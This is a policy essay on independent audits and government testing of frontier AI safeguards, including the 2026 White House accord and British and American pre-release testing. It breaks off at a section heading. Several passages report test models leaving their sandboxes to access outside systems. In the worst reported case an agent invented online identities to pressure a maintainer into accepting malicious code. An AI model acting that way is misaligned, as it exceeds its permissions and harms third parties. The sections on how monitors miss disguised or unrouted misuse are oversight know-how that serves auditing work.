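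The greatest difference between pollution audits and reviews of AI safeguards is that pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement. Two honest red teams can attack the same safeguards and get different results because one had a better idea. Paying reviewers for agreeing with another team could therefore discourage them from looking for unusual weaknesses. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman (2012), in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A body supervising AI reviewers could do this by having a filter switched off for some accounts in a test copy of the product. If a reviewer missed the change, the body would know that the reviewer lacked skill or effort, without needing to know how strong the real safeguards were.

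Honest reports changed the factories' behaviour because the regulator used them. In the year before the experiment, it cut off electricity or water at about 10% of the factories in the study. The main American agreement on outside AI audits includes no comparable penalty.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document named after the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

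The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
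3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

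The Trump administration changed its position when it backed independent AI audits. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted the groups best suited to review AI models because many had ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to calculate how to do the most good, and its supporters generally favour slowing AI development. A company could therefore have political as well as commercial reasons to avoid a particular reviewer.

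The accord had no deadlines at first. On October 4, Trump announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Members of the task force met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

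| Date | Commitment by each company |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

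No company appears to have named the auditor it will hire. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A board committee could therefore hold its January meeting without an audit report, and the company would still have met every deadline.

The companies can also hire auditors a month before their control standards are due. CNA (2026) quotes the White House as calling these "minimum internal standards", so each company may write the standard for its own audit. This is more serious because the accord requires the auditor to assess only whether controls are "operating as intended". A filter that its designers expected to stop half of all dangerous requests would pass if it stopped half. An auditor would also have to judge the design to find out whether stopping half is good enough.

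The accord lets each company choose its auditor. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* finds no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and no requirement to publish their reports. Two companies could therefore both claim to have kept the commitment, one after a six-month audit with full access to its systems and the other after a two-week audit of a few documents. Readers could tell these audits apart if each auditor stated which AI Assurance Level its work had reached, but the accord does not require this.

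A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, and no federal agency is responsible for supervising compliance. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the accord does not entitle one company to inspect another, and without published reports a company would have little evidence of whether a rival was complying. Pressure is more likely to come from the board committee, because directors who receive a written warning can't easily claim later that nobody told them. However, the accord does not oblige them to delay a release.

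### Private, government or licensed reviewers

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, either companies or nonprofits, under public supervision. They think governments should not have to provide all the expertise, staff and speed themselves. Private groups can also combine skills more freely. In an interview with Kahn, Brundage imagined teams of accountants, security testers, AI safety researchers and academics.

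Private auditors want to be hired again, which can discourage them from reporting problems. Supervision can reduce this problem, but auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though the regulator had the power to withdraw their certificates. A supervisor has to detect bad work before it can punish anyone, so it would need its own experts and access to some of the same confidential material. Even with private auditing, the government would still have to hire people who understand frontier models.

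Government reviewers don't compete for the developer's business. They can also use classified information about attackers, and a legislature can give them the power to demand records. But Fathom argues that governments can't keep up with the speed and complexity of AI. There is some support for this in Gujarat, where the High Court introduced private audits because government inspections had not enforced the pollution rules. However, Gujarat's regulator oversaw about 20,000 factories, while METR counted only twelve AI developers with published safety policies. A small government team could examine all twelve developers if it could pay enough to recruit and keep the right people.

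Political pressure is harder to avoid. An administration that wants its country's AI companies to stay ahead may not welcome a finding that delays a release, and one that dislikes a particular company may be too ready to accept one. Government reviewers would need protection from being fired over an unwelcome result, just as private reviewers need protection from losing a client.

Under Fathom's proposal, a government would set the outcomes that a safe AI system must achieve, and licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations would test whether systems achieved them. These organisations would examine the models with their own methods rather than only checking whether a company had followed its own procedures. Companies that passed would gain a mark of trust and more certainty about their legal position.

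Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI, and voluntary for lesser harms to people and property. Virginia ordered a study of Fathom's model in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. A draft federal bill released in June also provides for licensed verifiers. According to Fathom, OpenAI's proposal is weaker because it would let developers hire their own auditors and have the government set only the audit method. A common method would make results easier to compare, but each company could still decide how much risk to accept.

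An advantage of Fathom's plan is that the government sets the outcomes, but nobody yet knows how to do that well. The government would have to specify, for example, how much a model may increase the chance of a biological attack. The companies' own frameworks contain no such figure, and the evidence for estimating one is poor. If the government instead required "adequate" safeguards, the licensed organisations would decide what that meant, and developers could look for the most lenient one.

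Competition strengthens this temptation. In Gujarat, certified auditors competed for clients and sold reports for less than it cost to take the measurements. An AI verification mark that reduced a company's legal exposure would be worth far more than a pollution report, so a developer would have more reason to look for a lenient verifier. Fathom acknowledges part of the problem when it concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification.

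For catastrophic risks, the licensing body could also assign the reviewer and pay it a fixed fee from a levy on developers. This would copy two parts of the Gujarat experiment, and a government team could copy a third by repeating some of the reviewer's tests. Developers would probably object to admitting a reviewer they had not chosen, partly because they fear leaks. The licensing body could let them reject a reviewer for a specific security reason, provided that it decided whether the reason was good enough.

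## Why is monitoring by the developer not independent assurance?

Even a well-chosen reviewer leaves when the review is over, while the developer can watch its model every day. The developers' industry body is right that outside assessment can't replace this internal work, but it is still needed, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves.

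### What developers watch

During training, a developer can test successive versions of a model and scan the training tasks for any that might reward bad behaviour, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6. This produces a detailed record of how the model's abilities and habits developed. The public gets a summary of that record in a system card or risk report.

Once staff start using the model, the developer can monitor what it does on the company's computers. Other AI models, like OpenAI's monitors for Astra, read its actions and written reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Outsiders learn about this stage mainly from redacted risk reports and from incidents the company discloses. The leaders of AISI warned the British prime minister in a November 30 letter, described by Inc. Russia, that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release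 some of them.

In a staged release, the developer first gives the model to a limited group, such as the vetted organisations that use Mythos 5.2. The developer can then follow skilled people doing real work while they are few enough to study individually. After a public release, it has to rely on filters that flag dangerous exchanges and on software that looks for suspicious patterns across accounts. Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports of misuse they have stopped, but they choose the cases, and a list of detected attacks does not show how many went undetected.

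Monitoring can find problems that are too rare for a test to reveal. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every million exchanges. A test of 100,000 exchanges has only about a 10% chance of including a case, but a product with 10 million exchanges a day would produce about ten cases daily. Monitoring can also reveal changes after release, such as a new jailbreak spreading among users. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that detecting a mistake or an unauthorised action can trigger an automatic safeguard or human review. The records are also useful for investigating incidents later. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts such investigations as part of oversight, along with audits before deployment and monitoring during use.

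AISI also cautions in its primer that many monitoring techniques are new and that how well they work is poorly understood. When AISI tested unreleased models, it found that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### Monitoring and assurance compared

Suppose a developer monitors its biology filter perfectly competently. Its work would still differ from independent assurance on five points:

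| | Monitoring by the developer | Independent assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer decides what to watch and can change the monitor at any time | The reviewer decides what to examine, and the developer cannot end the review because of a bad result |
| Criteria | Internal rules that the developer can revise | Criteria that everyone can read before the review starts |
| Completeness | The developer has most of the data, and outsiders see a selection | The reviewer looks for missing evidence and reports any limits on access |
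| Conclusion | Alerts, counts and incident reports | A judgement on a specific claim, with a stated level of confidence |
| Bad result | The developer decides how to respond and whom to tell | The reviewer reports it to people who can act on it |

Brundage and colleagues do not think an internal audit team can provide credible assurance by itself, even if it is separate from the people who build the product. Some companies call such a team independent, but its members still work for the developer, which is why the White House accord asks for an external auditor as well.

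The developer has much more evidence than outside readers do, but this doesn't help them if they can't tell what the developer left out. METR relied on internal data to spot the understatement in Anthropic's public risk report. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors take random samples of the company's logs and systematically compare its public documents with its private ones.

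Outsiders who receive monitoring data also have to interpret it themselves. A change in the number of blocked biology requests, such as the drop between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, has more than one possible explanation. An insurer deciding whether to cover the developer needs someone to work out which explanation is right and take responsibility for the answer.

Developers sometimes delay their own work to address risks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay, and outsiders have no way to judge whether it was enough. An independent report would not guarantee a better response, since the company might ignore it, but it would at least inform people who have no reason to play down bad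 news.

### How an audit finding goes out of date

Assurance has a weakness that monitoring does not, because a reviewer examines a system at one time and its configuration then drifts. The developer might update the model, loosen a filter that annoys customers, or connect the model to new tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that a reviewer's conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

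The risk from small changes accumulates. Suppose a developer makes one change a week, each with a 2% chance of seriously weakening the safeguards. The chance that at least one has done so is 23% after three months and 65% after a year. A year-old audit would therefore probably describe safeguards that have since been seriously weakened, even if every change had looked harmless.

An audit finding therefore needs conditions under which it lapses. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate name the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the product, and define which changes are large enough to require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had examined the new system. For example, a finding that ten teams failed to get past a biology filter could lapse when any of these things happens:

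- The developer replaces the model or retrains the filter.
- The developer gives the model new tools or offers it through a new product.
- Somebody finds a jailbreak of a kind the ten teams did not try.
- Six months pass.

The third condition is necessary because attackers can make a finding obsolete even if the developer changes nothing. The time limit covers changes that nobody noticed.

Other industries already have similar rules. A company with an information security certificate must continuously maintain its controls, and an aviation company must apply to have its approval amended if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. AI developers change their products far more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review. Auditors would never finish if they had to review every change. But if the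 developer alone decided which changes counted, it could keep an outdated certificate by calling every change minor.

Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would cover the product's behaviour, which can change daily. Monitoring is therefore part of a good audit system, provided the auditor can trust the monitor.

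### Testing the monitor

An auditor can test a monitor by planting violations and counting how many it catches. Suppose the auditor sends 200 requests that break the developer's rules, using accounts that look like those of ordinary customers, and the monitor flags 180. The estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 93%.

A test with planted violations is much more informative than the developer's count of blocked requests, because the reviewer knows how many violations were planted. If the monitor catches 90% of them and also flags 900 real violations in a month, the reviewer can estimate that there were about 1,000 real violations and that the monitor missed about 100. This estimate is correct only if real violations are as easy to detect as the planted ones.

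The average may hide a weak spot. If 150 of the planted requests were blunt and 50 were carefully disguised, the monitor might have caught 148 of the blunt ones and 32 of the disguised ones. It would then detect only 64% of disguised requests, the kind skilled attackers send, with an interval of about 50% to 76%. The auditor should therefore report the result for each kind of violation and plant enough of each to measure it.

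A greater problem is misuse of a kind that nobody thought to include in the planted requests. Suppose 20% of real violations are of this kind and the monitor catches only 10% of them. Its overall detection rate falls to 74%, so the 900 flagged violations imply a total of about 1,220, with 320 missed. Planting more requests of the familiar kinds would narrow the confidence interval around 90% but would not correct this error.

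The monitor also can't flag traffic that does not pass through it, and a developer may have forgotten to connect it to a new product or internal tool. To find such gaps, the auditor needs a complete list of the ways to reach the model and has to send planted violations through each one.

A monitor can achieve a high detection rate by flagging almost everything, so the auditor also has to measure false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10 million daily exchanges are real violations, and that the monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. Staff would receive about 10,090 alerts a day, and fewer than 1% would be real. If they had time to read only half, they would find about 45 of the 100 violations. A better test would be to track each planted violation until somebody blocks the account or stops the task, and to record how long that took.

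The developer must not know which accounts belong to the auditor, or it could watch them more closely than the rest. Some outsiders have tested developers' internal monitoring but have not published a detection rate. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed. It gave its full report only to Anthropic.

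### Who noticed the 2026 test incidents?

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models being tested reached systems outside the test. These incidents give some evidence of how monitoring works in practice, including monitoring by outside testers.

OpenAI (2026) described two of the incidents on August 4. Both occurred at organisations testing OpenAI's models and were separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. In the first, AISI had given models internet access for a cybersecurity test and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models then went beyond the systems they were allowed to attack.

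| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 25 | AISI starts the test |
| July 28 | AISI's security monitoring detects unusual data transfers, and staff contain the activity within about an hour |
| August 3 | AISI informs OpenAI |
| August 4 | OpenAI informs the public |

AISI took up to three days to notice the problem. It then acted quickly, but took another six days to tell OpenAI. The second incident happened at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Irregular meant to run its test offline, but a set-up error left an internet connection open, and a model attacked a real website, apparently treating it as part of the test. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29, but OpenAI's account doesn't give the date of the test, so readers can't work out how long the problem lasted.

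In both cases, OpenAI heard about the incident from the tester. This shows that a developer's monitoring can miss what its models do in environments that other organisations run, though it does not prove that OpenAI's own monitoring was poor. OpenAI also had a narrow view of the AISI incident, because only two of the 19 events that AISI identified involved an OpenAI model. The other 17 involved models from another company.

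The incidents also show that outsiders do not necessarily monitor better. AISI is independent of OpenAI, yet it added real-time monitoring of its tests only after the incidents. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

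Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company quoted by Mowshowitz, objects that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show that the model had bad goals. Calvin says Anthropic later walked back this position. A faulty set-up can explain how a model got onto the internet, but it can't fully explain what the model did there. Outsiders need the records to judge that for themselves, but Anthropic holds the records and has an interest in the answer.

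### Putting evaluators inside the company

One way to make monitoring more independent is to embed evaluators from another organisation in the company, with access much like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes this one of five principles for a law on frontier AI. In an earlier essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. The evaluators could observe a model during training and question staff while decisions were still open, which a reviewer who arrives after the release can't do.

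The six METR employees embedded at Anthropic are the main test so far of giving outside evaluators employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the embedded staff work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. METR therefore controls its own conclusions, unlike an internal monitoring team.

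METR's evidence is still incomplete because it has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Protecting customers' privacy is a good reason to withhold their data, but doing so limits what METR can establish about misuse. METR could plant violations and study how the filters work, but it could not read real customers' exchanges to look for attacks that the filters had missed.

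Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company sells security services, but his concern is reasonable, because evaluators with employee-level access have as much to read as employees do. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot refuse its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could choose another evaluator next year.

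Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture also raises doubts about independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. One of Anthropic's evaluators is Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a finding that frightened customers away from AI could hurt its main business. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report, and no settled way to fund them.

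Companies have found it hard to keep their promises of full access. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both companies for committing to embedded evaluators but argues that neither is giving them everything an employee would have, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose the limits they place on access. Both requests are modest, and the disclosures would let readers see how far "employee-like" access falls short of what employees have.

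### Checks from outside the company

Automated checks need less cooperation. An outside body could run software that sends requests to the public product every day and raises an alarm when the answers differ from those the auditor approved. It could also test the monitor automatically by planting violations. If it planted 20 a week, the monitor normally caught 90% of them, and six or more misses in a week triggered an alarm, false alarms would occur about once every 20 months. If detection fell to 60%, the chance of an alarm in the first week would be 87%. A fall to 80% would be harder to notice because the chance of an alarm would be only 20% each week.

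Software like this has no access to the company's internal systems, so it would miss an unreleased model or a weaker filter for selected customers. The people running it would also be deliberately breaking the product's rules, and without legal protection, the developer could ban their accounts or threaten to sue. Brundage and colleagues want such protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, on condition that the auditors follow established practices.

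Incident reports would give a regulator information that no single company has. An agency with reports from every developer involved in the AISI and Irregular tests could have seen that models from different companies were escaping the same test environments. Rules that Anthropic proposed in June would require developers to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI and AISI would have met that deadline in July. But a deadline would not reveal incidents that a company fails to notice, and a company that can decide for itself what counts as serious may report very little.

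Governments could also ask for data on how people use the models, whether or not anything has gone wrong. AISI already gets some from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its November letter reports that in August Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was managing AI agents whose daily output equalled almost six eight-hour working days. A government can use figures like these to spot that AI research is speeding up, months before the resulting models reach the public. But many of the letter's figures are the developers' own estimates, and the companies share them with AISI voluntarily.

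Access to customers' conversations would be more useful for detecting misuse but much more dangerous, because people ask AI models about their health, politics and legal troubles. A safer arrangement would let a government auditor write a query, have it run on the developer's computers and receive only the totals. The auditor would still need to plant known cases to check that the query covered all the traffic. Within weeks of its letter, AISI plans to publish draft standards for monitoring frontier models, but they will be voluntary.

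## How do governments take part before a release?

A government that only receives figures from developers, as AISI does on the use of AI in research at Anthropic and OpenAI, knows more than the public but has no say in what the companies release. There are stronger ways to take part, and each asks more of the developer:

| Form of engagement | What the government needs | What the developer gives up |
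|---|---|---|
| Being told about a model | Officials who can act on the news | The secrecy of its release plans |
| Receiving test results | Staff who can tell a demanding test from a weak one | Confidential results, including unflattering ones |
| Testing the model | Early access, specialists, computers and secure premises | Control over the evidence, and some control over a dangerous model |
| Advising on safeguards | The product as customers will get it, details of its filters, and time to test repairs | Knowledge of its weak spots, and staff time |
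| Asking for a staged release | A reason for the delay and a view on who should get the model first | Early sales and some freedom to choose customers |
| Deciding on the release | Legal authority, a standard and a way to appeal | The final say |

If a developer tells them that a powerful model is coming, officials can warn hospitals and banks to fix their software, but they have to trust the developer's description of the model. Test results are more informative, but the developer chose the tests, so officials need colleagues who would notice flaws such as a token budget that was too low.

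Officials who test the model themselves get evidence that the developer did not select. But a developer takes a risk when it hands over a model with weakened safeguards. In AISI's July test, agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

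To advise on safeguards, officials have to attack the finished product, report what they find, and attack it again after the developer fixes the problems. This takes longer than measuring what the model can do, but it comes closest to checking the developer's claim that the safeguards are strong enough.

A staged release lets defenders use the model before attackers do. A developer can refuse a government's request for a staged release, but refusing is harder when that government is also a large customer and could use other laws against the company.

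A government with the legal power to decide on a release can use that power without taking any of the earlier steps. It could block a model it has never tested, or approve one based only on the developer's claims.

### CAISI's agreements

The main American testing body began as the AI Safety Institute, which the standards agency NIST set up in February 2024. That August it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the agreements as memoranda of understanding with no legal force. The institute planned to give the companies feedback together with its British counterpart, which had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

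The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the administration's directives.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not yet been released. Developers frequently gave it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where a tester could check a model's answer about a weapon against secret information without showing that information to the company.

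CAISI has little money for this work. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, CAISI's whole budget might pay for two or three audits at their highest assurance levels.

CAISI's public role shrank a month after the May announcement. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reprinted from The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to take down the announcement of the May agreements and to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. CAISI kept testing models internally. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's role, while White House advisers including David Sacks warned that overzealous testing by any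 agency could slow releases.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected to the ban on publishing. In a letter of June 26, he asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency that leads testing under the new order (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also wanted CAISI to publish its research where possible, partly because its reports had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. That is a fair reason, but the public also needs to know about weaknesses in American models.

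CAISI had not resumed publishing by November, when Associated Press reported that it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It also had no permanent director. The White House had forced out one director in April, days after his appointment, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and influence. This arrangement would also make it easier for the White House to soften a finding that embarrassed the administration or a favoured company.

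### The dispute over British access

AISI, which Britain set up in 2023, is the best-funded government body of its kind. It tests safeguards as well as capabilities, and its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 is one of the clearest results any government tester has made public. But Britain has no major AI developer of its own, and AISI's access depends on voluntary agreements with companies, most of them American. In September 2026 it became clear that this access also depends on the American government.

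Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the same week.

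Later in the month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI their newest models until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from Cairncross's office, which wanted time to secure American systems first. A senior US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, it did not stop AISI from testing Astra before release, so the British test may only have had to wait for the American one.

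There is a reasonable case for giving the US government a short head start, since each additional tester increases the risk that a dangerous model leaks, and the US government has the most American systems to protect. But a long one would have left testing before release to American agencies that had stopped publishing their results, and excluded a better-funded team with a record of breaking safeguards.

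The dispute eased on October 12, when Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said AISI would be able to test the latest models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the American policy. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan confirmed AISI was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list every model it could test. British ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

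AISI has since tested Anthropic's 5.2 model before its November release, so it does have access for now. Neither report of Narayan's speech describes a legal guarantee or explains whether American testers still go first. When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

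President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process for testing frontier models. A model would go through it as follows:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
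2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is above the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government can work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

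The 30 days end with the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If partners had a model for a month before everyone else, officials could have up to two months with it. But the order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would also comply. METR needs one or two weeks just to measure a model's time horizon. Thirty days is therefore enough for a serious test of capabilities, but leaves little time to find a weakness in the safeguards, wait for a repair and test again.

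Developers can't refuse the label, even if they decline to hand over a model. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, complains in Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA makes this decision with a benchmark "you can't see or contest". His objection is weaker before a release, because the NSA can't run its benchmark on a model it doesn't have. But the NSA could test the model after release, and the order requires the agencies to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order also creates no rights that developers could enforce in court, so they could not use it to challenge a label.

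The label has few direct consequences. A developer does not have to strengthen its safeguards, wait for the government's results or follow its advice. Another part of the order directs the government to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Officials would therefore treat a covered model both as a danger and as a tool they want defenders to have.

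The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The section therefore can't be the legal basis for a licence, but agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws, and the administration soon used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes the provision as a prohibition on licensing, which is broader than its wording.

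### Does the order test safeguards?

The order does not require anyone to test safeguards. The benchmarks measure how well a model can hack, which helps determine whether it has crossed a capability threshold. They do not measure how often attackers get past its refusals and filters, or whether the developer has switched on the protections it promised. The agencies may have added such tests to the framework they wrote under the order, but they have kept the framework secret. When a developer says the government has reviewed its model, the review may therefore have covered only the model's dangerous capabilities and not its safeguards.

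The order also leaves out biology, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. In September, Anthropic reported shutting down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks more broadly, so they can fill part of this gap.

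The design makes more sense as a way to give defenders a head start. If the NSA learns in June that a model due in July can break into a common type of server, it can help the owners fix the flaw before attackers get the model. The NSA knows this field well, and the government can act on its findings within weeks. Early notice helps much less in biology, because a government can't develop and distribute a vaccine in 30 days and may not know which disease to prepare for. Protection against biological misuse depends more on safeguards that work from the day of release.

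Even in cybersecurity, a head start can't replace safeguards. Some owners will not have fixed their systems when the 30 days end, and the developer's filters will then be one of the few protections those systems have against an attacker using the new model.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finalised the framework by early August. On August 4, officials briefed a handful of companies on it and said they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies outside the meeting might then stay out of the programme because they knew too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy also affects competition, because the administration left most open-source developers out of the preview and mainly large companies know the rules.

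CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". Readers can't tell from this whether the government found a problem or OpenAI changed anything.

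The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government responded with 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything of interest blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement in September. In early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still secret at that point, three months after the White House finished it.

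Some of the secrecy is necessary, because developers could train models on published test problems and criminals could copy published attacks. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials must withhold such details, but argues that they have no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It also argues that secrecy invites suspicion whatever the result, since people may attribute a pass to the developer's friends in the White House and a failure to its enemies there.

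Associated Press compares AI testing to car safety testing, and the comparison is partly useful. The US government crash-tests new cars and publishes the results, so buyers can use them without repeating the tests. AI testers would have to publish less, because their detailed findings, unlike a crash test report, could help someone carry out an attack. They could still say how long they had the model, which dangers they looked for and whether they tried to break the safeguards, so that the public could judge how thorough the testing was.

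### Tester, customer and promoter

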